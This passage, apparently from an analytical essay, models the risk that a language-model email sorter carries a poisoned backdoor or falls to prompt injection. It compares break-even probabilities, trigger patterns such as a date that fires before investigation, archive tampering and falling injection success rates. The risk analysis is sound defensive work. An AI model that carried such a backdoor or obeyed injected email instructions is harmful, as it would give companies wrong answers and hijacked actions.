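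Poisoning doesn't necessarily affect every company that uses the model. A trigger that appears in 0.1% of queries may come up in one query in a thousand at every company, or in every query at one company in a thousand. A file path containing a particular firm's name is closer to the second pattern, where that firm would get half a million wrong answers and the other 999 would get none. The temporary worker's false labels are an extreme case, since they affect only the company that trained on them.

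Shared failures are also easier to notice, because a discovery by one customer can protect the rest. Suppose somebody traces one wrong answer in every hundred to its cause. A single company would then discover the backdoor after about 100 errors instead of 500, which raises the break-even P from 0.2% to 1%. If 1,000 companies reported their findings to the developer, those 100 errors would be spread among all of them. This estimate is optimistic, because a wrong answer rarely reveals its cause, and an attacker could choose a trigger, such as a date, that makes every copy misbehave before anyone has time to investigate.

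### The archive's share of P

For the company with the email sorter, P has two parts: the chance that the pretrained model is poisoned, and the chance, Pₐ, that somebody has tampered with the labelled archive. Moving to build (a), the prompted sorter, removes only Pₐ. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how much it raises s, the injection success rate. If s is 0.1% in build (c), the fine-tuned base model, and 1% in build (a), the move adds 0.9 expected hijacks per million emails and avoids 500 × Pₐ errors. It is worthwhile if Pₐ is above about one in 550.

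Both success rates are assumptions. For build (b), s would barely change, so almost any risk of tampering makes the prompt the better choice. The company can estimate Pₐ by rechecking a sample of the archive.

### Rates that move

The rates change over a deployment, although all the formulas treat them as constant. If the 32% growth in malicious injections that Google saw over three months continued for a year, a would triple, and the break-even P would rise from 0.2% to 0.6%. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can automate their work. Meanwhile, s has been falling. It dropped from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, which would roughly cancel a tripling of a. Opus 5.5, which followed in September, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

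The inputs also depend on one another. An attacker whose emails stop working will look for another way in, so a fall in s could raise P. P also depends on r, because the 50% rate took about 500,000 poisoned documents. P should therefore be the chance of a poisoning large enough to produce that r, which must be lower than the chance that somebody has planted any poisoned documents.

P is unlikely to be measured directly. Even with a perfect scanner, which doesn't exist, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one model in 500 is poisoned would require testing about 1,500 independently pretrained models and finding all of them clean. Far fewer are in wide use, and many of those were trained on the same web crawls.
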